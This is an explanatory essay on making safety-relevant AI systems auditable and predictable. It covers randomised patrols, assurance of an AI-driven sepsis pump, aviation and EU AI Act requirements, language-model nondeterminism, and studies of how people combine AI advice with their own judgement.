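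When some targets matter more than others, the best strategy is random but uneven. Suppose one patrol guards two airport terminals. An attack on a guarded terminal fails, while an attack on an unguarded one is worth 3 to the attacker at the main terminal and 1 at the small one. If the patrol is always at the main terminal, the attacker goes to the small one and gains 1. If the patrol tosses a coin, the attacker goes to the main terminal and gains 1.5 on average. If the patrol guards the main terminal 75% of the time, the attacker gains 0.75 on average at either terminal, which is the lowest the patrol can achieve. This holds even if the attacker has watched long enough to learn the probabilities. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) describes that assumption as typical of work on these problems.

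Police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a system of this kind, called ARMOR, in 2007. According to *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016), it randomised the checkpoints on roads into the airport and the routes of dog patrols inside the terminals. The US Federal Air Marshal Service and the Coast Guard later adopted similar systems. *Facing Multiple Attacks in Adversarial Patrolling Games with Alarmed Targets* (2018) describes another that scheduled ticket checks on the Los Angeles Metro.

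*AI for Social Impact* (2020), by researchers who worked on ARMOR, reports that the police used the system for ten years and seized significantly more guns and drugs after introducing it. Attacks on airports are too rare to show whether ARMOR prevented any. Seizures are easier to count, but they could have risen for other reasons.

Another advantage of randomising by machine over relying on human whim is that an auditor can check it. The police can record the probabilities, the random draw and the schedule. As long as the draw stays secret until the patrol is over, an attacker who knows the probabilities still can't tell where the patrol will be. Afterwards, an auditor can confirm that the schedule came from the draw and that officers followed it. An officer who picks people to search "at random" leaves no such record, and can't easily show that race played no part in the choice.

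## Why safety-relevant systems are made predictable and auditable

Police can randomise their patrols and still satisfy an auditor by recording each random selection. Engineers want every safety-relevant system to be similarly auditable, meaning any system that could injure people if it failed, such as an aircraft's flight controls or a drug pump. Before anyone relies on such a system, its makers gather evidence that it is safe enough, a process called assurance. Unpredictable behaviour by the machine or the people who work with it makes that evidence harder to get.

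### Assuring an automatic pump

Suppose a hospital wants a pump that automatically starts giving fluid when an AI model flags a patient for sepsis. A nurse can stop the pump.

The engineers first specify which patients the pump may treat, how fast it may run and the total volume it may deliver. With ordinary software, they can write down each requirement and check the program against it. The model learned from examples, so it has no such list of requirements. The specification also has to cover what people do. If the engineers assume that a nurse will check for a dialysis catheter within five minutes, and only some nurses do, the pump will operate under conditions it was not designed for.

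Next they list the hazards, such as giving too much fluid to a patient with failing kidneys or giving fluid to the wrong patient, and work backwards to possible causes. A learned model can fail for reasons nobody thought to list, perhaps because a laboratory changed its units. People can also contribute to these hazards, as a nurse may silence an alarm that has gone off all night or assume that the pump has already checked for kidney disease.

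The engineers then have to show that something controls each hazard. A simple separate device could cut the flow after one litre, whatever the model recommends. They can check that device thoroughly without understanding the model. But half a litre may be too much for a dialysis patient, so that hazard needs another control. If the control is the nurse, the engineers need to know how often nurses intervene in time.

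Organisations often skip that evidence. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, argue that people use the phrase "human in the loop" to make AI systems sound safe without showing what the human achieves. They distinguish being informed from being in control. A nurse who can see the pump's readings is informed, but is in control only with the time and authority to stop it. A later section covers how often overseers catch errors in practice.

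Once the pump is in use, it keeps a log. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) describes the ideal as an auditable chain from the source data through the recommendation and decision to the action and its effect. Human judgement tends to leave a gap in that chain. A log of Adam Hart's refusal might show that a nurse declined to give fluid, but not that he had seen a catheter. When a judgement is intuitive, the person who made it may be unable to give the missing reason even if asked.

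If a patient dies in the care of a nurse working with an AI model, investigators will want to rerun the model on the same inputs. If those inputs can produce different outputs, the fault may not reappear, so a normal result doesn't rule out a fault in the original run. Investigators can't rerun the nurse's decisions. The nurse can explain what happened, but already knows the outcome and may sincerely but wrongly remember having had doubts. Once engineers have found the fault and changed the model, they also have to determine how much of their earlier evidence still applies.

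### Repeatable, bounded and reconstructable

People who ask for a "predictable" system may want the same output every time, behaviour that stays within stated limits, or a record that lets someone reconstruct each decision. A system can have any one of these without the others.

| System | Same output for the same input | Stays within stated limits | Decisions can be reconstructed |
|---|---|---|---|
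| A fixed neural network that sets doses, with no cap and no log | Yes | No | No |
| A model that varies its doses at random, behind a device that caps them, with no log | No | Yes | No |
| A doctor with complete discretion who writes down every finding and reason | No | No | Yes |

The neural network might give the same fatal dose every time it treats the same unusual patient. The cap on the second system protects patients from a large overdose, but investigators could never find out why one patient got 40 ml and another got 60 ml. The doctor's notes can help the next patient, but nothing prevents the doctor from making a dangerous choice today. A random patrol has limits and a record, but it would be useless if it were repeatable.

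For safety, limits and records usually matter more than repeatability. If the log stores what the model did, investigators can study the decision without reproducing it. Repeatability still makes testing and debugging much easier, and it matters for fairness when similar people should get similar treatment.

Both people and language models can explain a decision with a plausible reason that played no part in it, so a reason given afterwards isn't enough to reconstruct how the decision was made.

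### Why language models give different answers

A language model writes by choosing one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. It gives each candidate token *i* a score *z*ᵢ, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

*T* is the temperature. Suppose the software is choosing between two tokens, "admit" with a score of 2 and "discharge" with 1.5. At a temperature of 1, it picks "admit" 62% of the time. At 0.2, it picks "admit" 92% of the time. At 0, it picks the token with the highest score.

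Answers can still vary at temperature 0 because of rounding. A computer that keeps only three digits can get different totals for 100, 0.4 and 0.4, depending on the order in which it adds them. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds to 100, and adding the other 0.4 leaves 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds to 101. Real computers keep more digits but have the same problem. The servers that run language models process many users' requests together, and the size of the group can change the order in which they add numbers. A user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. The differences are tiny, but when two tokens are nearly tied, they can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that choice.

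Engineers can remove this variation. In 2025 Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, sent one model the same request 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. After they rewrote the calculations to keep the order of addition fixed, all 1,000 answers were identical, though the model ran more slowly. An organisation that wants repeatable answers must also keep using the same version of the model and save any web pages or documents the model looked up.

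A model that gives the same answer to the same request every time can still be hard to predict. Testing one request shows only how the model responds to that exact wording, and a small change may produce a different answer.

### Why testing is not enough

Testing a system for a long time without a failure shows less than people tend to expect. If failures happen independently at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of getting through *n* hours without one is e^(−λ*n*). The 95% upper bound on λ is the rate at which so long a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

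e^(−λ*n*) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 / *n* ≈ 3/*n*

After 3,000 hours without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as one failure in 1,000 hours.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free hours needed | Time needed with 1,000 units running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 3 hours |
| 1 in a million hours | 3 million | 125 days |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | about 340 years |

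Aviation regulators generally want failures that could destroy an airliner to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. No manufacturer can show this by testing alone, because it would take 3 billion hours without a failure, and a single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion. The calculation also assumes that the test conditions match real use and that the system stays the same, so a manufacturer that updates the software can't simply count the old hours toward the new version.

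The same arithmetic applies to people. A nurse who catches all 300 dangerous orders in a trial could still have a true miss rate of 1%.

Engineers reach very low rates by combining tests with arguments about the design. One way is to use two separate channels, so that the system fails only if both do. Each channel needs 100,000 failure-free hours to bring its upper bound down to 3 in 100,000 per hour. If the channels fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same hour is then at most about

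0.00003 × 0.00003 = 0.0000000009

or just under one in a billion. But independence is a strong assumption. If only one in a thousand of the first channel's failures also affects the second, the joint rate is about 30 in a billion. Two models trained on similar data may well fail on the same unusual input, and a long test of each one separately wouldn't show this.

Engineers can also prove that a simple component behaves as intended. A proof that the pump's cut-off works for every possible input covers cases that no tester would have tried, so engineers often put a small, checkable device around a complicated model and rely on the device for the strongest safety claims.

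### How aviation regulators treat machine learning

Aviation has long relied on engineers tracing each piece of software back to a written requirement. The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA (2026), says this is difficult with machine learning because a model's behaviour depends heavily on its training data and may be hard to describe fully as requirements. EASA wants developers to provide other evidence.

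A developer first declares an operational domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to work. For a camera system that recognises runways, this might be paved runways in daylight, above a minimum visibility. The developer then shows that the training and test data represent those conditions, that the model performs well on cases not used in training, and that small disturbances don't degrade its performance. After approval, the operator watches for declining performance or changes in conditions.

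The declared domain has taken over much of the role of written requirements, so it has to be precise. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, notes that EASA gives developers no further guidance on how to define it, and proposes using tables with a set format.

EASA expects more evidence where people rely more heavily on the AI. It distinguishes between systems that only process information, those that assist a person, those that act under human oversight, and those that act with little or no human intervention. A tool may need no approval of its own if someone fully and independently verifies its output. Unpredictable models can therefore be used in safety work to propose things that something more reliable can check. EASA also warns that a human in the loop is not enough by itself. It asks whether the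 person's role is realistic both in normal operation and when something goes wrong.

A model that keeps learning in service is harder to assure. According to a European research call on CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, nobody can predict the exact behaviour of such a system in advance. Freezing the model before approval avoids this problem, because the evidence then describes the same model that is used in flight. However, the model can't adapt to new conditions until its developer has assured another version.

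These rules are not yet final. EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025 and was still presenting them as a proposal in September 2026. In June 2026 it released further draft guidance on systems that learn by trial and error and on operations where the human may be absent. EASA said in its 2023 roadmap that it had already begun applying its early guidance to individual certification projects through special conditions.

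### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 legally requires several of these engineering practices for systems it classes as high-risk. Some are high-risk because of their use, such as screening job applicants. Others are safety components of products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, names "unpredictable model behaviour" as one of the risks these requirements address.

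*Article 12* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can spot risks and substantial changes and monitor how the systems operate. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, the log must include when someone used the system, which database it searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result.

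The European Commission's *Article 14*, on human oversight, requires the developer to supply the system in a form that lets overseers understand its limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it safely. At least two competent people must separately confirm a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that oversight is aimed particularly at risks that remain after the developer has met the EU AI Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and robustness.

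The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must keep the logs they control for a suitable period, normally at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and tell the provider and the authorities.

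These articles mainly require records and the means to intervene. They do not require a system to produce the same output every time, or overseers to catch any particular share of errors. A hospital could therefore supply the training, the authority and the stop button and still have nurses who approve everything.

The logs may also miss the human part of a decision. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that records of inputs, outputs and errors are insufficient when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from confusion over who was responsible for what, or from oversight that nobody carried out. For example, a log entry shows that a nurse pressed "approve", but not whether the nurse looked at the patient first.

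No organisation has to meet these duties yet. They were due to apply from August 2026 for listed uses and August 2027 for products, but the amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. The EU blamed delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The exemption gives developers a reason to leave old designs alone, which keeps the systems' behaviour stable but may discourage improvements.

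*What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that aviation keeps its own approval system, but the Commission must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it makes aviation rules. The amendment moved machinery to a similar arrangement.

### Stanislav Petrov and the missile alarm

People who argue against relying on rules and machines often cite Stanislav Petrov. On 26 September 1983 he was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre when its satellites reported one missile launch from the United States, then four more. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false, and he was right. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had apparently triggered it.

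Petrov later spoke of a gut feeling and put the odds at about even, but he also gave reasons. He had learned to expect that a real American attack would involve a huge number of missiles, so five made no sense. He had trained as an engineer, knew the satellite system was new, and didn't fully trust it. Ground radar showed nothing, although missiles launched from America would have taken several minutes to come into view.

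Petrov knew some things that the warning software did not use. Engineers could have written at least part of this knowledge into the system, for instance by having it treat a very small attack as suspicious. His training also gave him the expectation he used to reject the alarm. His decision was therefore hardly a case of human unpredictability overriding procedure, though another officer with the same training might still have passed the warning on.

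No one knows whether Petrov prevented a war. His job was to report an attack, and his superiors, who would have had to decide whether to retaliate, might have waited for radar confirmation. They later reprimanded him for not filling in the operations log during the crisis. He said that he had a telephone in one hand and an intercom in the other. This is an extreme example of why automatic logs are useful, since people can be too busy to write during the moments that investigators most want to understand.

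In July 1988 the crew of an American warship, the USS *Vincennes*, had a few minutes to interpret their sensor data. They mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Some of the crew had reported that the aircraft was descending towards them, but the ship's computer system had recorded it climbing. Investigators could establish this only because the recordings survived. In this case, trusting the data over the crew's impression would have saved lives.

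### US Airways Flight 1549

On 15 January 2009 an Airbus A320 hit a flock of geese soon after leaving New York's LaGuardia airport and lost almost all thrust in both engines. About three and a half minutes later, Captain Chesley Sullenberger landed the plane on the Hudson River. All 155 people on board survived.

The airline's checklist for losing both engines was written for an aircraft flying much higher, with more time to try restarting them. Sullenberger and the first officer, Jeffrey Skiles, got through only part of it. Sullenberger started the auxiliary power unit, a small backup generator, well before the checklist called for it, which helped keep the aircraft's electrical systems running. He also judged that they couldn't safely reach a runway. Pilots who re-created the flight in a simulator sometimes got back to LaGuardia if they turned at once, but a run that allowed 35 seconds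 to recognise the problem and decide what to do failed.

This was real judgement in conditions the checklist wasn't written for, and it also drew on a great deal of preparation. Sullenberger had flown almost 20,000 hours, and airlines train crews to divide tasks in an emergency, so he flew while Skiles worked on the engines. The aircraft's computers also helped by preventing it from slowing so far that it stalled, so Sullenberger could pull back hard on the controls before touchdown without losing lift altogether. Predictable automation made it easier for him to improvise, because he didn't have to wonder what it would do.

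The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated, credited the crew's decisions and teamwork, the cabin crew's evacuation and the quick arrival of rescuers. It also credited luck, because the aircraft happened to carry rafts for long flights over water even though the rules didn't require them on that route.

Experienced pilots can also misjudge an engine failure. In January 1989 the crew of a British Midland Boeing 737 noticed vibration and smoke after part of the left engine broke, but shut down the right one. The captain had relied partly on his understanding of the air-conditioning system, which was more accurate for other aircraft he had flown than for this one. The symptoms eased when the crew throttled back the healthy engine, which seemed to confirm the diagnosis. The damaged engine then failed on the approach to East Midlands Airport, and 47 people died.

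### Remembered successes and recorded failures

Petrov and Sullenberger are remembered because they succeeded, so their cases can't show how often human judgement helps in an emergency. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that people depart from procedure in 1,000 emergencies, and that this helps in 50, makes things worse in 100 and changes nothing in the rest. If half of the successes become famous but only a tenth of the harmful departures do, the public hears 25 stories in favour of departing from procedure and 10 against, even though departures did harm twice as often as good.

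Accident files can have the opposite bias. Investigators look closely at crashes and often find that somebody made a mistake or broke a rule. They rarely investigate flights where a pilot noticed a small problem, dealt with it and landed on time. Counting only accidents therefore makes people look like a source of error that engineers should remove.

To estimate how often departures from procedure help, an organisation also has to look at ordinary work. Some airlines put trained observers in the cockpit on routine flights to record problems, mistakes and how the crew handled them. But the observers will almost never see an emergency as rare as a double engine failure, so airlines learn little about such emergencies this way.

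### How adaptation prevents and causes accidents

Safety researcher Erik Hollnagel argues that successes and failures largely come from the same source. Procedures never quite fit the situation, because no one can foresee every shortage, interruption or unusual patient. People adjust what they do to fill the gaps, usually so smoothly that nobody notices. In his 2014 book *Safety-I and Safety-II*, Hollnagel contrasts the usual aim of minimising what goes wrong with the aim of maximising what goes right. The second aim requires organisations to study everyday adjustments as well as accidents.

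Industrial disputes offer some everyday support for this view. Workers can badly slow an organisation by "working to rule", which means doing exactly what the rulebook requires and nothing more. If the written procedures described the whole job, following them wouldn't cause much disruption.

But adaptations can also be deadly. In 1999, workers at a nuclear fuel plant in Tokaimura, Japan, were mixing a uranium solution in steel buckets to avoid using the slower approved equipment. They poured too much of it into one tank and started a nuclear chain reaction that killed two of them. Jens Rasmussen, an engineer who studied human error, explained that people under pressure to save money and effort keep finding easier ways to work, and each shortcut that causes no accident makes the next one look safe. Eventually the shortcuts become routine and use up the safety margin, so one more small change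 is enough to cause an accident.

This account is more useful for explaining accidents afterwards than for helping a supervisor decide which adaptation to allow. It does suggest some useful questions, such as whether the person can reverse the decision if it turns out to be wrong. A nurse who pauses the pump to examine a patient can restart it a minute later, but the crew of the *Vincennes* could not recall their missiles. Another question is whether the people who designed the procedure will hear about the change. The regulator never approved the bucket method that had become routine at Tokaimura, so nobody outside the company had checked whether it was safe.

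American aviation law allows for both discretion and review. In an emergency that needs immediate action, a pilot may break any of the general flight rules as far as the emergency requires. The regulator can then ask for a written report explaining why. A hospital could similarly let nurses stop the sepsis pump immediately and ask them why once the patient is safe. If many of the reports mentioned dialysis catheters, the engineers could add a check for dialysis to the pump.

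## What happens when people act on AI advice

In the earlier example of recovery times, the hospital could calculate that the surgeon's departure from the model deserved a weight of one quarter. At work, the surgeon usually sees the model's advice and decides in a few moments how much it should count. Useful advice can therefore make a decision worse if the person combines it badly with what they already know.

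### When agreement misleads

Suppose one patient in a thousand has a certain disease. A physician suspects it in 70% of the patients who have it and in 1% of those who don't, and an AI does equally well. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, calculate how likely a patient is to have the disease when both suspect it. Based on the physician's suspicion alone, the chance is 6.5%. If the AI also suspects it, and worked from separate evidence, the chance rises to 83%.

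If the AI reads the same scan as the physician and makes exactly the same mistakes, its agreement adds no information, and the chance is still 6.5%. A physician who treats the AI as an independent second opinion will believe the chance is 83% and may start a risky treatment. Amin and colleagues call this mistake correlation neglect, which means treating advice as independent of one's own information when both draw on shared evidence.

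They express the effect of advice as a subtraction:

benefit of advice = value of the AI's new information − loss from using the advice badly

The first term is the improvement that someone who used the advice perfectly would get. The second is how far a person's actual decisions fall short of that improvement. If the second is larger, the person would have done better without the advice.

The amount of new information depends on the information overlap, λ, the share of the AI's information that the person already has. If the AI uses ten equally informative clues and a physician already knows six, the overlap is 60%. If a new version of the AI has mainly improved at reading clues the physician already reads well, it can score higher on tests but be little more useful to the physician.

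### How double-counting adds up

The model measures the strength of information by its precision, which is one divided by the variance of its errors. Write τ₀ for the strength of general knowledge about such cases, τₕ for the person's own information, τₐ for the AI's, and *T* for the total of the three. Someone who neglects correlation has a mean squared error of

1/*T* + 2λτₐ/*T*²

The first term is what the error would be if everything the AI contributed were new. The second is the penalty for overlap.

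If all three strengths are 1, the person and the AI each have an error of 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5 when working alone.

| Information overlap | Error if the person uses the advice perfectly | Error if the person counts shared evidence twice |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.412 | 0.422 |
| 60% | 0.444 | 0.467 |
| 80% | 0.474 | 0.511 |

At 80% overlap, the AI's new information improves the result by 0.026 (0.500 − 0.474), but double-counting worsens it by 0.037 (0.511 − 0.474), so the advice leaves the person slightly worse off.

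Amin and colleagues find three patterns as the AI improves. The next table shows them for the same person, whose own information still has a strength of 1.

| Information overlap | Person alone does best | Person with AI does best | AI alone does best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Never | AI's strength below 1.71 | Above 1.71 |
| 60% | Below 0.40 | 0.40 to 1.21 | Above 1.21 |
| 80% | Below 1 | Never | Above 1 |

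When the overlap is below 50%, even a weak AI helps, because more of its advice is new than repeated. At intermediate overlap, a weak AI does harm but a better one helps. At high overlap (above 75% in this example), the person with AI is never the best choice.

In all three patterns, a strong enough AI does better alone than with the person, who keeps giving the shared evidence too much weight. Someone who combined the information perfectly would never do worse than the AI. Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is unavoidable if AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it. But the AI also has to find enough evidence. With an overlap of 10%, it would need almost six times as much information as the person to do better alone, and the records it can read may not contain that much.

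In the model, overlap is a fairly stable feature of a field. As an AI reads more records of the same kind, the person already knows roughly the same share of what it learns. A new source, such as a camera in the ward, can change that share. Developers can also lower the overlap by training the AI to predict what people miss.

### Radiologists with an AI's predictions

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested how specialists combine an AI's predictions with their own reading. In the experiment, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays of 324 past patients and gave the probability of each abnormality. They read some X-rays with no other information, some with the AI's probabilities, some with the patient's clinical history, and some with both. The AI was trained on about 224,000 X-rays but received only the image, so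 the clinical history gave the radiologists information that the AI didn't have.

Most of the radiologists saw each patient once. Another 33 read the same patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings, and 35 read each patient first without the AI and then with it. These repeated readings let the researchers see how the AI changed a radiologist's opinion of the same patient. They treated the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the correct answer.

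The AI would rate a patient with an abnormality as more likely to have it than a patient without one about 85% of the time. On this measure it outperformed 78% of the radiologists. A statistical formula that combined the AI's prediction with a radiologist's reading reached 88%, so using both could improve on the AI alone.

Seeing the AI's predictions moved radiologists' probability estimates 18.3% closer to the AI's, but made them no more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history reduced their error by 4%. The AI's predictions made readings more accurate when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, and less accurate when it was unsure. They also made readings less accurate when the radiologists had been confident, without the AI, that nothing was wrong.

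To find out why, the researchers estimated how much weight the radiologists gave each source. Someone correctly combining two independent sources would give each a weight of 1. The radiologists gave their own reading a weight of 0.88 and the AI's evidence only 0.26. They also treated the two as independent, although both were based largely on the same image.

These two mistakes can shift a person's estimate in opposite directions. Suppose a radiologist sees a 20% chance of an abnormality, which is odds of 1 to 4, and the AI's prediction taken by itself would multiply those odds by 4. With the estimated weights, the radiologist reports about 30%. That is too low if the AI used separate evidence, because the right answer would then be 50%. But if the AI's prediction was based on a shadow the radiologist had already considered, 30% is too high, because the answer should have stayed at 20%.

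Giving the AI too little weight wouldn't make its advice harmful by itself, because the radiologist would still move in the right direction, only not far enough. Ignoring the overlap can do harm. In 22.5% of readings, accounting for the overlap would have reversed the direction in which the radiologist should have moved, and in those readings the advice increased the error. Real radiologists made both mistakes, but the model of Amin and colleagues includes only the second.

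Forty-eight percent of the radiologists did improve with the AI, but Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases should still go to either the radiologist or the AI alone. They caution that this may not hold for generative AI, since their system was an older image classifier that gave only a probability. They also had to judge accuracy against expert opinion, because many chest conditions have no definitive test.

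### What the experiments show together

Vaccaro and colleagues drew on 420 papers for *AutoAnalysis*, the October 2026 review that found augmentation but not synergy on average. They report results as Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores, slightly corrected for small samples. If exam marks have a typical spread of ten points, a *g* of 0.5 is a difference of five points.

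People working with AI did better on average than people working alone (*g* = 0.53). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would outscore about 70% of people without it. But the combination did worse on average than whichever of the two, person or AI, was better alone (*g* = −0.35). On the same assumption, its average result would beat only about 36% of the better one's results.

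An earlier review, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), found much the same with mostly older kinds of AI. It pooled 370 comparisons from 74 papers. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the better of the people or the AI alone (*g* = −0.23). The two reviews share almost no studies, so the newer one is close to an independent check. Its lower figure of −0.35 doesn't show that collaboration has got worse, because the margins of error around the two figures overlap.

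In the 2024 review, people and AI together did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). In one set of experiments that used the same design for several tasks, people sorting pictures of birds were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI.

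Giving the person and the AI different parts of a task may help. In the 2026 review, both augmentation and synergy were greater when the work was divided this way. The 2024 review had found only three experiments that fixed such a division in advance, too few to draw a conclusion. Explanations from the AI were associated with greater augmentation in the 2026 review, but not with greater synergy. In the 2024 review, they made no clear difference to either.

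These comparisons are exploratory. The researchers tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways too. About 93% of the variation in results reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance. The −0.35 figure comes from only 54 experiments, and leaving out the most unusual ones shrinks it to −0.20. Gains over people alone were larger in smaller experiments, which may mean that 0.53 is too high.

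### When overruling the AI pays off

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, work out what a person has to do for their decisions with an AI to be better than either would make alone. In a yes-or-no decision, the person might give an answer, see the AI's answer, then give a final one. If they never change an answer that the AI agrees with, they can improve on the AI only by overruling it. Each correct overruling adds a right answer and each mistaken one loses a right answer, so the person and AI together do better than the AI alone only if more than half of the overrulings are correct.

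By the same reasoning, the combination beats the person alone only if more than half of the person's switches to the AI's answer are right. When the AI is more accurate than the person, the first condition is enough, because anything that beats the AI also beats the person.

Campagner and colleagues applied this to seven studies of clinicians. Their counts show how often the clinicians were right when they overruled the AI.

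| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Clinicians with AI | Correct when overruling the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeding in the gut | 73% | 83% | 78% | 39% |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% |
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 46% |
| Lesions in the small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 49% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 59% |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 79% |
| Spinal fractures | 79% | 78% | 88% | 83% |

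Clinicians using AI were more accurate than either clinicians or AI alone in the last three studies, where they were right more than half the time when they overruled the AI. Clinicians occasionally changed an answer the AI agreed with, but not often enough to affect which studies showed this improvement. These three were also the only studies in which clinicians alone were more accurate than the AI, which is consistent with the 2024 review. Five of the seven studies used a simulated AI. The large gain in the spinal study is uncertain because it included only seven doctors and 12 X-rays.

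In the four failures, clinicians kept their own answer in 68% to 87% of their disagreements with the AI, even though the AI was right in 56% to 68% of them. They overruled it too often, much as Agarwal's radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight. Campagner and colleagues describe the failures as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, but their counts don't fit that explanation well.

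### Learning when the AI is wrong

People can overrule an AI well only if they know when it is likely to be wrong, and most experiments give them no chance to learn this. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 review. The typical study was a single session of 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on the correct answers. An AI that is right 90% of the time makes about three mistakes in 30 cases, so participants would have struggled to see a pattern even if someone had pointed the mistakes out.

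Only ten of the papers included conditions with feedback on the correct answers.

| Conditions in the experiment | *g* against the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| No feedback | −0.17 |
| Feedback | 0.12 |
| Explanations but no feedback | −0.31 |
| Explanations and feedback | 0.30 |

An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, and people learn from feedback which explanations to distrust. But the margins of error are wide enough that both figures for feedback are compatible with no synergy. None of the studies compared otherwise identical groups with and without feedback, so something else about the ten papers could explain the difference.

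*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) has since made that comparison. Participants answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with a language model. The model always argued for the right answer with some participants and for the wrong one with others. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they went along with the helpful model 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they went along with the unhelpful model 48% of the time and the helpful one no more often, at 38%.

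People therefore couldn't judge the model from its arguments. They trusted it at first and became wary only when they were shown a few correct answers and saw that it was wrong. Learning to distrust a model that is always wrong is easier than what a radiologist has to learn, because the errors soon become obvious. A good medical AI is usually right, so the radiologist has to find out which kinds of image it misreads.

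Many workplaces can't supply quick feedback. Kahneman and Klein set such feedback as a condition for trusting any intuition, and the condition applies equally to intuitions about when to trust the AI. A hospital could make up for slow feedback by having staff practise on past cases with known outcomes, including cases where the AI was wrong.

Experience alone changes how people use AI, though not necessarily for the better. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists over more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI that detects blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first and 12% by the second year. Over the study, each radiologist's monthly number of scans nearly doubled, and patient mortality didn't change. The radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually right, or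 they may have had less time to question its findings. The hospital would need to know how often they still caught its false alarms to tell which explanation is correct.

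## Rules for dividing decisions between people and AI

The clinicians who overruled an AI too often were free to choose when to do it. An organisation can instead decide in advance which cases go to a person and which to the AI. To do this, it needs a deferral rule, which passes a case to a person when the AI would probably do worse than the person would.

### When a case should go to a person

The basic rule compares expected losses. A case should go to a person when

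*p*ₘ*L* > *p*ₕ*L* + *c*

Here *p*ₘ is the chance that the model gets this case wrong, *p*ₕ is the chance that the person does, *L* is the loss from an error and *c* is the cost of a review. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, proposes such a rule for software that reads invoices and bank statements.

Suppose an error costs *L* = 1,000, a human review costs *c* = 40 and people get *p*ₕ = 5% of cases wrong. A person's decision then costs 0.05 × 1,000 + 40 = 90 on average. If the model has an 8% chance of being wrong, its decision costs 80 on average, so the case stays with the model. At 12%, the model's decision costs 120, so the case should go to a person. The dividing line is a model error chance of *p*ₕ + *c*/*L*, or 9%.

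At 8%, the person is still more accurate than the model, but not by enough to justify the cost of the review. If an error cost 10,000, the threshold would fall to 5.4% and the same case should go to the person.

Which cases to refer therefore depends on more than the model's confidence. When reviewers have time for only one more case, they should take the one with the largest expected saving, *p*ₘ*L* − *p*ₕ*L* − *c*. An invoice with a 12% chance of error and 1,000 at stake has an expected saving of 30. One with a 10% chance and 5,000 at stake has an expected saving of 210, so reviewers should take it first even though the model is more confident about it.

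### Measuring people on the cases they would get

The 5% in the example has to be people's error rate on the referred cases, because an invoice that is hard for the model, such as a smudged one, may also be hard for the clerk. If clerks get 5% of all invoices wrong but 10% of those the model is unsure about, their decision on a referred invoice costs 140, so the case with a 12% chance of model error should have stayed with the model.

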